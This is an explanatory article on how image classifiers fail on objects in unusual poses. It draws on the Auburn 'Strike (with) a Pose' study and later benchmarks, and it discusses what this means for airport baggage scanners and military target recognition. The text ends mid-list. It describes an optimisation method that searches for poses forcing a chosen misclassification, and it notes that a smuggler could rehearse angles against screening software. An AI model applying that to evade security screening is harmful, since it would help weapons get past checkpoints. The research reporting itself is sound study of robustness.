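# Image recognition in security screening and military target recognition: the risks of brittle classifiers

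## How recognition software is used at checkpoints and in weapons, and what makes it brittle

Image recognition software identifies objects in pictures or other sensor data. Airports run it on X-ray images of baggage to find guns, knives and other banned items. Armed forces run it on video, infrared and radar data to find vehicles, people and drones. The software can be accurate under familiar conditions but fail sharply when conditions change modestly, a weakness engineers call brittleness. For example, it may fail to recognize a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar angle.

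In 2019 Gizmodo asked Anh Nguyen, a computer scientist at Auburn University in Alabama, for a mundane example of where errors in image recognition would matter. Nguyen had just helped to show that image classifiers mislabel everyday objects in odd positions. Nguyen named warehouse and household robots, which have to pick up things lying at any angle, as well as airport bag scanning and automated target recognition on the battlefield. Nobody arranges the objects for the camera in these settings, so a knife in a suitcase may lie at any angle. The software therefore cannot rely on seeing objects in what Nguyen called "canonical poses", the positions in which people usually photograph them, such as a bus upright and seen from the front or side.

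This was an inference, and Nguyen had tested neither kind of system. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the interview, the Auburn team used computer-drawn objects such as buses, taxis and traffic lights to test classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. X-ray images differ from photographs, and a company that builds baggage software can scan guns from as many angles as it likes. Still, the inference has some support from the industry. Suppliers of checkpoint software surveyed for the *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) by CASRA, a Swiss research centre, repeatedly mentioned that their products detect many prohibited items less well in certain orientations. Measuring the size of this drop would require tests on baggage and military images.

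### From labelled images to a confidence score

A classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to an image. Developers build one by training a neural network on images that people have already labelled. The network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. For each training image, it computes a score for every label on the list. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct label would score higher next time. Inception-v3, the Google classifier at the centre of the Auburn experiment, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its highest-scoring label is correct for about 77% of ImageNet images.

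In the last step of the calculation, the network converts its raw scores $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \cdots + e^{z_n}}$$

The model outputs the label with the largest $p_i$, and that $p_i$ is its confidence. Because the $p_i$ values must add up to 1 across a fixed list of labels, the model always outputs some label from the list, even when the picture shows something that is not on it.

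A model's confidence score is useful only to the extent that it matches the model's accuracy, and how well the two match is called calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 900 of them are right. If only 600 are right, the model is overconfident, and anyone who relies on the score will trust it too much. A model that is well calibrated on one set of images may be poorly calibrated on another. Alcorn and colleagues note that models often give wrong labels with high confidence to inputs unlike their training data. This matters less at checkpoints, because most of the suppliers that CASRA surveyed do not show the screener a confidence score by default.

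Checkpoints and weapons mostly need a detector, a program that finds objects in an image, marks where they are and labels them. Its training data takes extra work to prepare, because somebody has to draw a box around every object. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) describes an early project with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs American airport screening. No collection of boxed and labelled images contained threats in X-rayed luggage, so the researchers hid firearms, sharp and blunt objects, and liquids in cluttered bags, scanned the bags, and boxed and labelled each threat. A detector trained on such scans learns from whatever angles the threats happened to be packed at.

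The military counterpart is automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects and labels targets in sensor data. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter, describes a basic two-stage design. A fast prescreener picks out anything that stands out from the background, and a classifier then discards the clutter and assigns the remaining objects to categories. Engineers call it aided target recognition when the software advises a person who makes the decision.

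### Pose, and what lies outside the training data

An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera or scanner. Six numbers describe it. Three give the position (left or right, up or down, near or far), and three give the rotation: yaw (turning the nose left or right), pitch (tipping it up or down) and roll (leaning to one side). Changing any of these numbers can change almost every pixel of the image, even though the object itself stays the same.

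If nearly all the buses in the training photographs are upright, a photograph of a bus on its side is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data the model trained on. Nothing in training pushed the weights towards the right answer for that picture, so whatever label the network gives it is a by-product of what the network learned from other pictures.

Nguyen told Gizmodo that the team had seen two sorts of failure. A taxi in a position that no photographer would have had the chance to capture was classified as a forklift. A fire truck, rotated only slightly, was classified as a school bus with near-certain confidence. The second failure is arguably worse for testers. They can list the views missing from the training data and collect images of them, but if a small turn can change the answer, success at one angle is weak evidence about the angles next to it.

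### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A miss is a real threat or target that the system fails to flag. A false alarm is a harmless object that it flags as a threat or target. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the standard arithmetic:

$$P_d = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{real targets present}}, \qquad P_{\text{miss}} = 1 - P_d$$

The detection rate $P_d$ means little by itself, because a program that declared a target at every pixel would reach 100%. The detector gives each candidate a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which a candidate counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

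False alarms are also hard to count. One rock in a video can set off 30 of them in a second, and testers have to agree beforehand whether that counts as one error or 30. The chapter estimates that to verify a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres, testers would need to know what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

For brittleness, the chapter's more important warning is that a measured rate predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data. Moving the threshold does not solve this problem. If a weapon at an odd angle scores below thousands of harmless objects, any threshold low enough to catch the weapon will also flag those objects.

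### Three causes of failure

Not every mistake by a recognition system is a case of brittleness. These systems can fail in at least three ways, which need different repairs.

Recognition software can fail on an unaltered object seen from an unfamiliar angle. Training on more views can help, and so can capturing the object from a second angle. CASRA reports that software on scanners with two views is less prone to these misses, because an orientation that is difficult in one view is often easier in the other. Nguyen similarly advised adding sensors to self-driving cars instead of relying on images alone.

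Recognition software can also fail when a vehicle's appearance is changed by netting, paint, damage or a bush in front of it. Seeing the vehicle from a familiar angle may not help in these cases, and the usual remedy is to train the software on altered examples. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Army trains its aided target recognition models on imagery from a range of environments so that they can spot hidden or camouflaged targets.

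The last problem is wrong or outdated information, which no image model could correct. The textbook chapter mentions the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank that may belong to an enemy or to a NATO army. Even a flawless classifier would only label it a T-72, not identify whose it is. The same problem arises with a military truck and its civilian equivalent. That information has to come from another source, such as a report of where friendly units are or a record of who now occupies a building. If that source is out of date, a strike can be a mistake even when the software identifies everything in the picture correctly.

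One incident may have more than one of these causes. To attribute a failure to viewing angle, an investigator needs evidence that the same system recognises the same unaltered object from another side. Public accounts of failures rarely include that evidence.

### Where the software sits

Conventional checkpoint scanners make flat X-ray images of a bag from one or more directions, while computed tomography (CT) machines scan it from many directions and build a three-dimensional image. TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by July 2026, according to AFAR's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*. Software then analyses the image to detect explosives by the materials in the bag, and newer automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) detect weapons and other banned objects largely by shape. An APIDS usually draws a coloured box around a suspected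 item on the screener's monitor. On a CT machine the screener can rotate the image through 360 degrees, and if doubt remains an officer searches the bag by hand (TSA, 2020). Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reports that Frankfurt, which runs an APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners, also leaves the final decision to staff.

In a weapon system, software analyses sensor data and passes the results to an operator, who decides whether to proceed towards a strike. *How in-house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (Military Times, 2024) describes a system that American soldiers used in an exercise in Louisiana. They flew a drone over the opposing force's vehicles to collect data for an app called Shrike to process. On a later flight, according to the division's commander, the software could recognise the type of a vehicle under netting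 from an exposed wheel, a bumper or part of a windshield. It then drafted a request for artillery fire, which a soldier approved or rejected. The sequence took less than a minute, against an Army standard of five to eight minutes. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a system that the Army tested in 2025, in which the drone launched itself, searched an area and sent back the targets it had detected. A squad leader in that test liked being able to choose which target to nominate for attack.

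### What each error costs

A false alarm at a checkpoint causes a few minutes' delay and some embarrassment. For example, an officer opens a bag in which the software has marked a knife and finds a metal bag support. These delays add up because so many bags are screened. TSA screened more than 2 billion carry-on bags in a single year, according to Popular Science's *What do TSA bag scanners actually see?*, so each additional percentage point of bags falsely flagged would mean some 20 million more bags to check. Suppliers reported false-alarm rates to CASRA ranging from almost zero to 10%, though each supplier measured its own product on its own items. There are far fewer misses than false alarms because few passengers carry weapons, but a miss is far more serious because a weapon may reach the aircraft.

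In a weapon system, both kinds of error are serious. After a miss, the enemy vehicle or drone can still attack. A false alarm may kill civilians or friendly troops, which no later check can undo, or it may waste ammunition. In the Louisiana exercise, soldiers set out circuit boards that imitated the electronic signals of a headquarters, and the opposing force used half its artillery on them, although this deceived radio sensors rather than image software. An airport can set its threshold low and accept the extra searches, but neither a low nor a high threshold is comparably safe for a commander.

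Both at checkpoints and in weapons, the human reviewer is much better placed to catch the software's false alarms than its misses. A person reviewing flagged images can reject a false alarm, but a miss produces nothing to review unless somebody also looks at the unflagged images. Ordinary checkpoint screeners do look at them, but that is changing. For checked bags at Long Beach Airport in California, TSA already lets explosives-detection software clear a bag and sends only the flagged images to an officer. This practice, called alarm-only viewing, is now coming to cabin baggage. Bielby (2026) reported that a product from the manufacturer Smiths Detection gained European certification for it in April 2026, and in June the supplier SeeTrue (2026) announced that TSA had demonstrated its version at Nashville's airport. With alarm-only viewing, if the software misses a weapon because of its angle,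 the weapon goes through without anyone having seen the image.

Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) describes a project to add aided target recognition to gun turrets on vehicles and later to soldiers' small arms. The software has to tell drones from birds, with vehicles and people as secondary targets. The Pentagon insists on a human in the loop and wants the software to detect drones beyond 600 metres, flying at 30 metres per second or more. A drone detected at 600 metres and flying straight in at 30 metres per second would arrive in 20 seconds, so the operator would have at most that long to notice a software error.

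## The 2018 Auburn experiment on objects in unusual poses

A team from Auburn University and the software company Adobe wrote *Strike (with) a Pose* and presented it at a computer vision conference in June 2019. They were mainly thinking of self-driving cars, and one of their first examples is a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They drew their test objects by computer, so they could turn a bus to any angle.

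### Thirty objects and a renderer

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models from online marketplaces and kept the best 30, each matching one ImageNet category. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a jeep. The other ten were things often seen on a street, including a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. Each model is a mesh of flat triangles, nearly 10,000 on average, covered with a realistic surface image. A program called a renderer computes a two-dimensional picture from the mesh, lighting, background and camera settings.

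The team first checked that Inception-v3 could recognise the 3D models from ordinary angles. They stood each object upright, turned it in steps of 30 degrees and rendered it at three distances, which gave 36 views per object. The classifier labelled 83.23% of these views correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.78. Its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs was lower, at 77.45%, but the team had picked the 3D models partly because the classifier recognised them well. The supplementary materials for *Strike (with) a Pose* also describe 56 renders posed to match real photographs. The classifier gave the render and the photograph the same top label in 71.43% of these pairs, so the renders are reasonable but imperfect substitutes for photographs.

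### Three million random poses per object

For the main test, the team drew each object's yaw, pitch and roll at random from the full 360 degrees. They also randomised its position, requiring only that its centre stay inside the picture and its depth within a set range. They rendered a million poses of each object in bright light, a million in medium light and a million in dim light. An answer counted as correct only if the classifier's first choice was the object's ImageNet label.

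Median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Accuracy was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and highest for the umbrella, at 49.88%. The mean, calculated from the paper's list, is about 7%, higher than the median because a few objects were recognized far more often than the rest. Lighting affected accuracy much less than pose did. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst lighting.

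The wrong answers varied widely. Across the 30 objects, the classifier used 990 of its 1,000 labels. In one render it labelled a school bus a punching bag, with a confidence that rounds to 1.0, but the median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones. A confidence cutoff would therefore have removed many errors, though not all, along with many correct answers. Errors with a confidence of 0.7 or more occurred throughout the range of angles and positions, so an engineer could not avoid them with a simple list of bad angles.

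### What the 3.09% includes

*Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* (Kunz, 2019), Adobe's own account of the work, reported failure in 97 percent of the objects' poses. This figure is correct for the poses the team sampled, but it does not estimate how often a camera on a real road would be fooled. Random sampling gives a bus standing on its nose as much weight as a bus on its wheels, and a distant bus as much weight as a near one. It can also place an object's centre at the edge of the picture, which cuts off roughly half of the object.

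Distance clearly contributed to the errors, since the correctly classified objects clustered close to the camera. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) gives a sense of how much. Abbas and Deny reused the Auburn rendering method with 17 objects and 38 networks, many of them newer than Inception-v3. When they rotated each object about one axis, centred and at a fixed distance, accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points on average and by 45.5 for the worst network. When they rotated objects about all three axes and varied the distance, the worst network lost 78.2 points, close to the 80 points between Auburn's 83.23% and 3.09%.

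For most networks, multiplying the chances of a right answer under each change predicted these combined losses well. For example, a network that is right 60% of the time on rotated objects and 50% of the time on distant ones should be right about 30% of the time on objects that are both. Much of Auburn's very low figure may therefore come from combining several difficulties.

Some views also do not show enough to identify the object. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. ImageNet makes this worse by having separate labels for jeeps, pickups, minivans, minibuses and estate cars. In the Auburn results, all eight objects that scored below 1% were vehicles of this kind. Calling a minivan a minibus counted as a full error, although the difference would hardly matter for avoiding a collision. The Auburn paper gives no human score on the same random poses,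 so we do not know what share of the errors a person would have avoided. It is probably large, because Ollikka and Abbas (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people are very good at recognizing such images when they have enough time to look.

The team placed the randomly posed objects on a plain grey background so that the classifier had to rely on the object rather than the road around it. The 36 ordinary views had a white background, so the two main figures come from slightly different kinds of picture. The grey background probably made the task harder, because Abbas and Deny found that it lowered most networks' accuracy on unusual poses. But the Auburn team also easily found failing poses against real background photographs, so the grey background was not essential to the failures.

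Distance and backgrounds cannot explain all the errors. The team ran five balls through the same random sampling, and the classifier mislabelled the three soccer balls only 4% or 5% of the time. It mislabelled a volleyball 47% of the time and a ping-pong ball 48%, though often with near misses such as "golf ball". A ball looks much the same from every side, so if distance were the main problem, the classifier should have often mislabelled the soccer balls too. The team cautions that the soccer ball's distinctive pattern, or a wider variety of ball photographs in ImageNet, could also explain the low error rate on soccer balls. In another check, the team held 15 four-wheeled vehicles at one close position and varied only pitch and roll. The classifier failed on all 15 vehicles in 83% of the sampled poses.

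The experiment shows that Inception-v3's good score on ImageNet did not predict how well it would recognize the same kinds of objects from other views. The 3.09% figure does not apply to checkpoints or targeting systems, because the experiment used no X-ray scanner, infrared camera or radar, and none of the objects was a weapon or a military vehicle.

### How small a turn can cause an error

A second test comes closer to isolating the viewing angle. For each object, the team took 100 random poses that the classifier had labelled correctly. They changed one of the six pose numbers to 100 new random values and kept the other five constant. The figures below are all medians.

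| What changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change found to cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Left–right position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Up–down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's size in the image |

The first column is arguably more useful than the well-known 3.09% figure for judging the effect of viewing angle. The classifier recognised every object at the start, so no object was too far away or too badly cut off to identify. Changing only the pitch, to a random angle, then caused an error 83% of the time.

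To get the 8.02° in the second column, the team recorded, for each starting pose, the smallest pitch change that had produced an error. They took the median of those 100 values for each object, and then the median across the 30 objects. So in a typical case, the closest failure they found was about 8 degrees away, which doesn't mean that any turn of 8 degrees fools the classifier. Of a hundred random angles spread around a circle, only about four fall within 8 degrees of the start, and in that typical case the classifier got all of these right. With so few tries, a finer search might have found a failure at a smaller angle.

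The 8.02° figure also depends on the starting poses, which were random poses that the classifier happened to get right. Many were probably odd views already, near the limit of what it could recognise, so the figure does not describe an upright bus seen from the front. It is less precise than it looks, because it is 0.14 radians converted to degrees.

*Lost in Translation* (2024), a paper on small image shifts, names two quantities that people tend to confuse. Consistency is the chance that a classifier's answer stays the same after a random small change to the image. Adversarial robustness is the chance that it stays the same after the worst change an opponent could choose from the permitted set, so it is lower by definition.

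Even for flat pictures, a classifier can be much less accurate on the worst-case pose than on a random one. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, was right on 75.96% of the unaltered photographs and 63.39% of the randomly altered ones. When the researchers tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each photograph and counted it as correct only if the classifier was right on all of them, accuracy fell to 31.42%. The classifier could also be wrong about a photograph at one angle, right at a slightly larger one and wrong again beyond it.

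For a security system, the failure rate over random poses is the appropriate figure for a traveller who forgot about a pocketknife and packed it more or less at random. If a smuggler can rehearse against the same software, the worst case matters more, because the smuggler can search for the angle most likely to escape detection.

### Searching for a chosen mistake

The Auburn team also tried to produce particular mistakes on purpose, for example by finding a pose in which the classifier would call a fire engine a bobsled. They wrote the problem as

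$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t\big(R(\mathbf{w}; \phi)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the six pose numbers, and $\phi$ for everything that stays fixed: the object's shape and surface, the background, the camera and the lighting. The renderer $R$ turns these into a picture, and $f_t$ is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label $t$ for that picture. The solution $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the pose that maximizes this confidence.

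The search began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 depths, and kept the one that gave the wrong label the highest confidence. It then improved that pose in small steps. At each step the program estimated how a slight change in each pose number $w_i$ would affect the loss $L$, a measure that falls as confidence in the wrong label rises:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001$$

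The program moved the object slightly each way, rendered both versions and compared the results. It then shifted the whole pose in the direction that lowered the loss, and repeated this 100 times. The team targeted the 50 most common wrong labels for each object. The median success rate was 92%, compared with 78% for random search alone. A second renderer, designed to calculate directly how the loss changes with pose, reached only 32%, although its settings were not fully comparable.

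This method requires repeated access to the classifier, and it can only produce labels that the object's fixed shape and surface allow. The 3.09% figure came from turning objects at random, without this method.

### The case that real photographs fail too

To check whether the failures were specific to computer graphics, the team collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each kind of object. They then posed their 3D models to match. The classifier also failed on 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs of objects in unusual poses. It got about 45% of the renders right when the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture. Since it had mislabelled every photograph, this suggests that the 3D models were if anything easier to recognise than real objects. One photograph of a school bus, reproduced by Alcorn and colleagues, was labelled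 "snowplow" with a confidence of 0.92.

The team also filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles. The classifier recognised all four in their usual positions and mislabelled them in some of the other frames.

This is good evidence that the failures exist outside the renderer. It doesn't show how common they are, because the team selected photographs and frames that had already fooled the classifier. Abbas and Deny's tests on videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects give a rough idea of the frequency. The 38 networks they tested did only 5.2 points worse on these images than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. But the videos leave out many of the hardest views, such as a bench seen from underneath.

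### Other models failed on the same poses

The team tested whether a second classifier would catch the first one's mistakes. For each object, they gave two other ImageNet classifiers 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. The median error rate was 99.9% for AlexNet, an older network, and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

These rates are less informative than they look. In the retraining test described below, AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so it would have failed on nearly any set of poses. The three classifiers also often made different mistakes. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its errors. A system that raised an alert whenever two classifiers disagreed would therefore have flagged many of these failures, though it would not have identified the object.

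The team also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on MS COCO, a different collection of photographs with only 80 categories. They could use just 13 of the 30 objects, because YOLOv3 had no matching category for the others or did not recognise them well to begin with. Its accuracy on these 13 objects was 93.80% for ordinary views, 81.03% for random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, and 24.50% for poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

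The drop from 81.03% to 24.50% shows that the two models tended to fail on the same cases. Overly specific labels cannot explain all of the errors, because MS COCO has one label for all trucks, yet YOLOv3 got only 1.11% of the moving-van poses right. Accuracy varied widely between objects, however, from 0.30% for the school bus to 69.85% for the jeans.

Alcorn and colleagues suggest that models may share these failures because nearly all the training photographs show the same few poses, or because the models are fragile even close to poses they know. The team searched about 1,300 training photographs in each of several categories and found no close matches to the failing poses, which supports the first explanation.

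### What retraining did and did not fix

The team tried the obvious remedy of adding the missing views to the training data. They added 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects to the ImageNet photographs and retrained AlexNet on the combined set. When they tested the retrained network on a million new random poses of each object, the median error rate had fallen from 99.67% to 6.7%.

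The Auburn team also tested the retrained network on seven new object models from the same categories, such as a different school bus. The error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Learning to recognise one bus from almost any angle did little to help the network recognise other buses.

Even the success on known objects may be overstated. All the added images had a plain grey background and belonged to 30 new categories created for them. According to the supplementary materials, the network may have used the grey background to tell the new categories from the original 1,000, and then identified the 30 objects by features unrelated to their shape.

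This was a harsh test of whether more data helps, because the added training data included only one new model per category. The result is strong evidence that many views of a single example are not enough, but it gives little evidence about the effect of many examples. The team thought many more objects might well help, but no suitable collection existed at the time.

In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) later used a larger set of 1,000 computer-made objects in 100 categories. They trained on nine objects in each category and kept the tenth for testing. They searched for the views that a ResNet-50 classifier found hardest and trained it on those. Its accuracy on similarly hard views of the test objects rose from 8.98% to 59.61%. A classifier trained on random views instead reached only 33.52%.

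The training made the classifier much better at recognizing computer-made objects from strange angles, but it helped little with real photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that includes objects in uncommon positions, accuracy rose only from 35.92% to 37.39%.

Training on a much larger collection of images helped more. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) assembled 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects, mixing renders with frames from real videos. They used these to retrain versions of CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures to captions. Average accuracy on tests with unusual viewpoints rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, though performance on some other tests fell slightly.

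Training on more examples may not help equally with every kind of rotation. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021), Cooper, Harari and colleagues trained networks on 50 objects at a time, showing between 10 and 40 of them from every direction and the rest only from a narrow range. Showing more objects from every direction improved recognition of the others in new orientations, but only when the new view was roughly a familiar one rotated within the image plane. For example, if a network had been trained on one aeroplane only from above, training it on other aeroplanes from every direction could help it recognise that view turned sideways, but not the same aeroplane nose-on.

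If the same holds for X-ray images, a company training software to find knives would need scans of many different knives, each shown flat, edge-on and point-on.

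## How newer models handle unusual poses

The Auburn team tested networks that were common in 2018, and developers have since trained much larger ones on far more pictures. In a 2024 test, the best of the newer models recognised everyday objects in odd positions about as well as people did. Smaller networks still lose much of their accuracy on these views, and even strong models are poor at judging how far an object has turned.

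### More pictures and larger networks

All 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested in 2022 did worse on turned objects than on upright ones. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million, had the smallest drop in accuracy, 14.5 percentage points. Because this is the difference between its accuracy on upright and on turned objects, its error rate on turned objects must be at least 14.5%. Ollikka and Abbas later incorrectly gave 14.5% as the share of random poses that the network got wrong.

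When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects about all three axes and varied their distance, EfficientNet-L2 was right 75% of the time. Inception-v3 had scored 3.09% in Auburn's similar test with other objects. EfficientNet-L2 labelled a forklift correctly from almost every direction. Some of its errors were ones a person would also make, such as mistaking a hammerhead shark for another shark when its head was out of view. It also made stranger errors, labelling a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine when each was turned by 90 degrees. All 38 networks did worst at rotations of around 90 degrees.

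Extra training images helped little unless the network was also large. EfficientNet-B7 had the same 300 million images and the same training method as EfficientNet-L2, but 66 million weights instead of 480 million, and it did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images. The training method mattered as well. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that SWAG's developers only cropped and flipped their training images, while EfficientNet-L2 also trained on rotated and skewed copies.

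Those rotated copies made the Noisy Student networks very robust to rotating the whole picture, but less robust to rotating the object in depth. This is unsurprising, since rotating a photograph of a bus tilts the bus but doesn't show its underside.

### People and models on the same images

Ollikka and Abbas wanted to know how well people would recognise objects in such images. They took 3D models of 51 kinds of object, rendered each in 180 random rotations, and ran the images through EfficientNet-L2. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view the network had labelled correctly and one it had mislabelled. Six objects had no mislabelled view because the network got all 180 rotations right, so the final set had 147 images.

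Each question offered two labels, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet-L2's guesses, so random guessing would score 50%. The team tested 24 people, five networks that process only images, and several vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

| | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
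| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Vision-only networks, average of five | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 94.1% | 62.5% |

A score of 70% is worse than it sounds when there are only two options. Suppose a network recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses at the rest. Its accuracy is then

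$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

This gives a $k$ of about 40% for SWAG's 70.1% and about 98% for people with unlimited time. These estimates are rough because the wrong label was often plausible.

The team chose almost half of the rotated images because they had fooled one network, EfficientNet-L2, and other networks tend to fail on the same images. The five vision-only networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had got right and 54.2% on those it had got wrong. Their overall score of 67.1% therefore understates how accurate they would be on randomly chosen poses. Even on the easier images, though, SWAG scored only 82%, while people were nearly perfect.

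The same split is useful for planning a second check. GPT-4o scored 18 points lower on the images that had fooled EfficientNet-L2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32 points lower. The difference was 4.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and was not statistically significant for people. So a person, or a model as robust as Gemini, would have caught many errors that another ordinary network would have repeated.

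It is unclear why Gemini did so well. The format may have helped the vision-language models in general, because they received both possible labels with the picture and could compare them, as people could. The vision-only networks scored all 1,000 ImageNet labels without being given the two options, and the team then compared the scores for those two. But Claude and GPT-4o had the same advantage as Gemini and did worse, so Google's training data may be part of the explanation. Each object also appeared alone, without any background, which isolates the effect of rotation but makes the task much easier than finding something in a packed suitcase.

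### What extra viewing time does

Half of the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering checkerboard followed for half a second, to interrupt further processing of the image, before the two labels appeared. At 150 milliseconds, people were as accurate on upright objects as they were with unlimited time, but they still made errors on 11.6% of the rotated ones. The brain evidently has to do extra work to recognise an object in an odd position.

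Ollikka and Abbas list several possible reasons why people need extra time to recognize objects in unusual poses. The brain may need longer to gather enough detail, signals may have to loop back from later visual areas to earlier ones, or the eyes may have to move from one part of the object to another. Eye movements cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy had already risen from 69.8% to 88.4% by 150 milliseconds, before they could have contributed much. A vision-only network has no equivalent to these processes, because it makes one pass of fixed length through its calculations, however unusual the picture is.

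Older experiments on mental rotation support the same conclusion. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* that people judging whether two pictures show the same block figure take about a second longer for every 60 degrees between the views. Khazoum and colleagues let participants in virtual reality turn one of the figures with a thumbstick. On average, participants made about one large turn, left the figure anywhere within 45 degrees of the other, and then answered. This suggests that people need only a roughly familiar view to make the comparison.

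People given 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the networks but made errors on different images, so it would be wrong to conclude that a hurried person is no better than a network. All five networks labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matchsticks, while most people recognised its overall shape even at a glance. With no time limit, participants took only two seconds on average, so the experiment does not show that baggage screeners are too rushed. However, participants had only one uncluttered object and two labels to consider.

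Some newer models can also spend more computation on a hard picture by writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested this on eye-chart symbols that point left, right, up or down. On the charts whose symbols pointed left, up or down, Grok read between 54% and 64% of the symbols correctly in its fast mode and at least 95.6% in its thinking mode. Gemini, in fast mode, read the right-pointing chart almost perfectly but got every symbol on the upward-pointing chart wrong, a difference that an average over all four directions would have hidden.

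### Recognising an object and judging its angle

Many of the tests from 2026 measure how accurately a model can judge how far an object has turned. People can easily misread low scores on these tests as failures of recognition, but a model recognises a rotated object by giving the same answer whatever the angle, without having to measure it.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,109 questions based on photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. It was used to test 12 vision-language models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When shown two photographs of a product, GPT-5.4 was right 97.9% of the time about whether the product had turned. When asked whether the turn was small (under 60 degrees), medium or large (over 120 degrees), it was right 53.1% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the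 time, and people were right 88.9% of the time.

Both people and models had trouble identifying the exact angle. With nine angles to choose from, people picked the right one 56.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 34.6% of the time. People's mistakes were usually near misses, such as 45 degrees for 30, but in the three open models that Wang and colleagues examined closely, between 92% and nearly 100% of answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. These models answered in almost the same pattern when the researchers removed the pictures. Their answers came largely from how common those numbers are in text.

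None of these questions required the model to name anything, so a low score on OR-Bench is no evidence that a model would fail to recognise a knife on its edge. The 97.9% is no evidence of recognition either, since a model can notice that two photographs differ without identifying what is in them.

The models fail partly because they do not use information they already have. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to the numbers inside three of the models, just before each produced its answer. On the small, medium or large question, the formula scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the formula scored only 15 to 32 points, so much of the information was also missing. Far more information survives about rotations within the flat picture. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) recovered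 such angles to within about 3 degrees from three widely used vision encoders, the components that convert an image into numbers for the rest of the model.

This suggests a fairly easy repair, which Wang and colleagues tried. They trained a small add-on to read the rough angle from a model's internal numbers, then gave the result to the model as text. Average scores on the eight OR-Bench tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points across three models.

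Other tests from 2026 found similar weaknesses:

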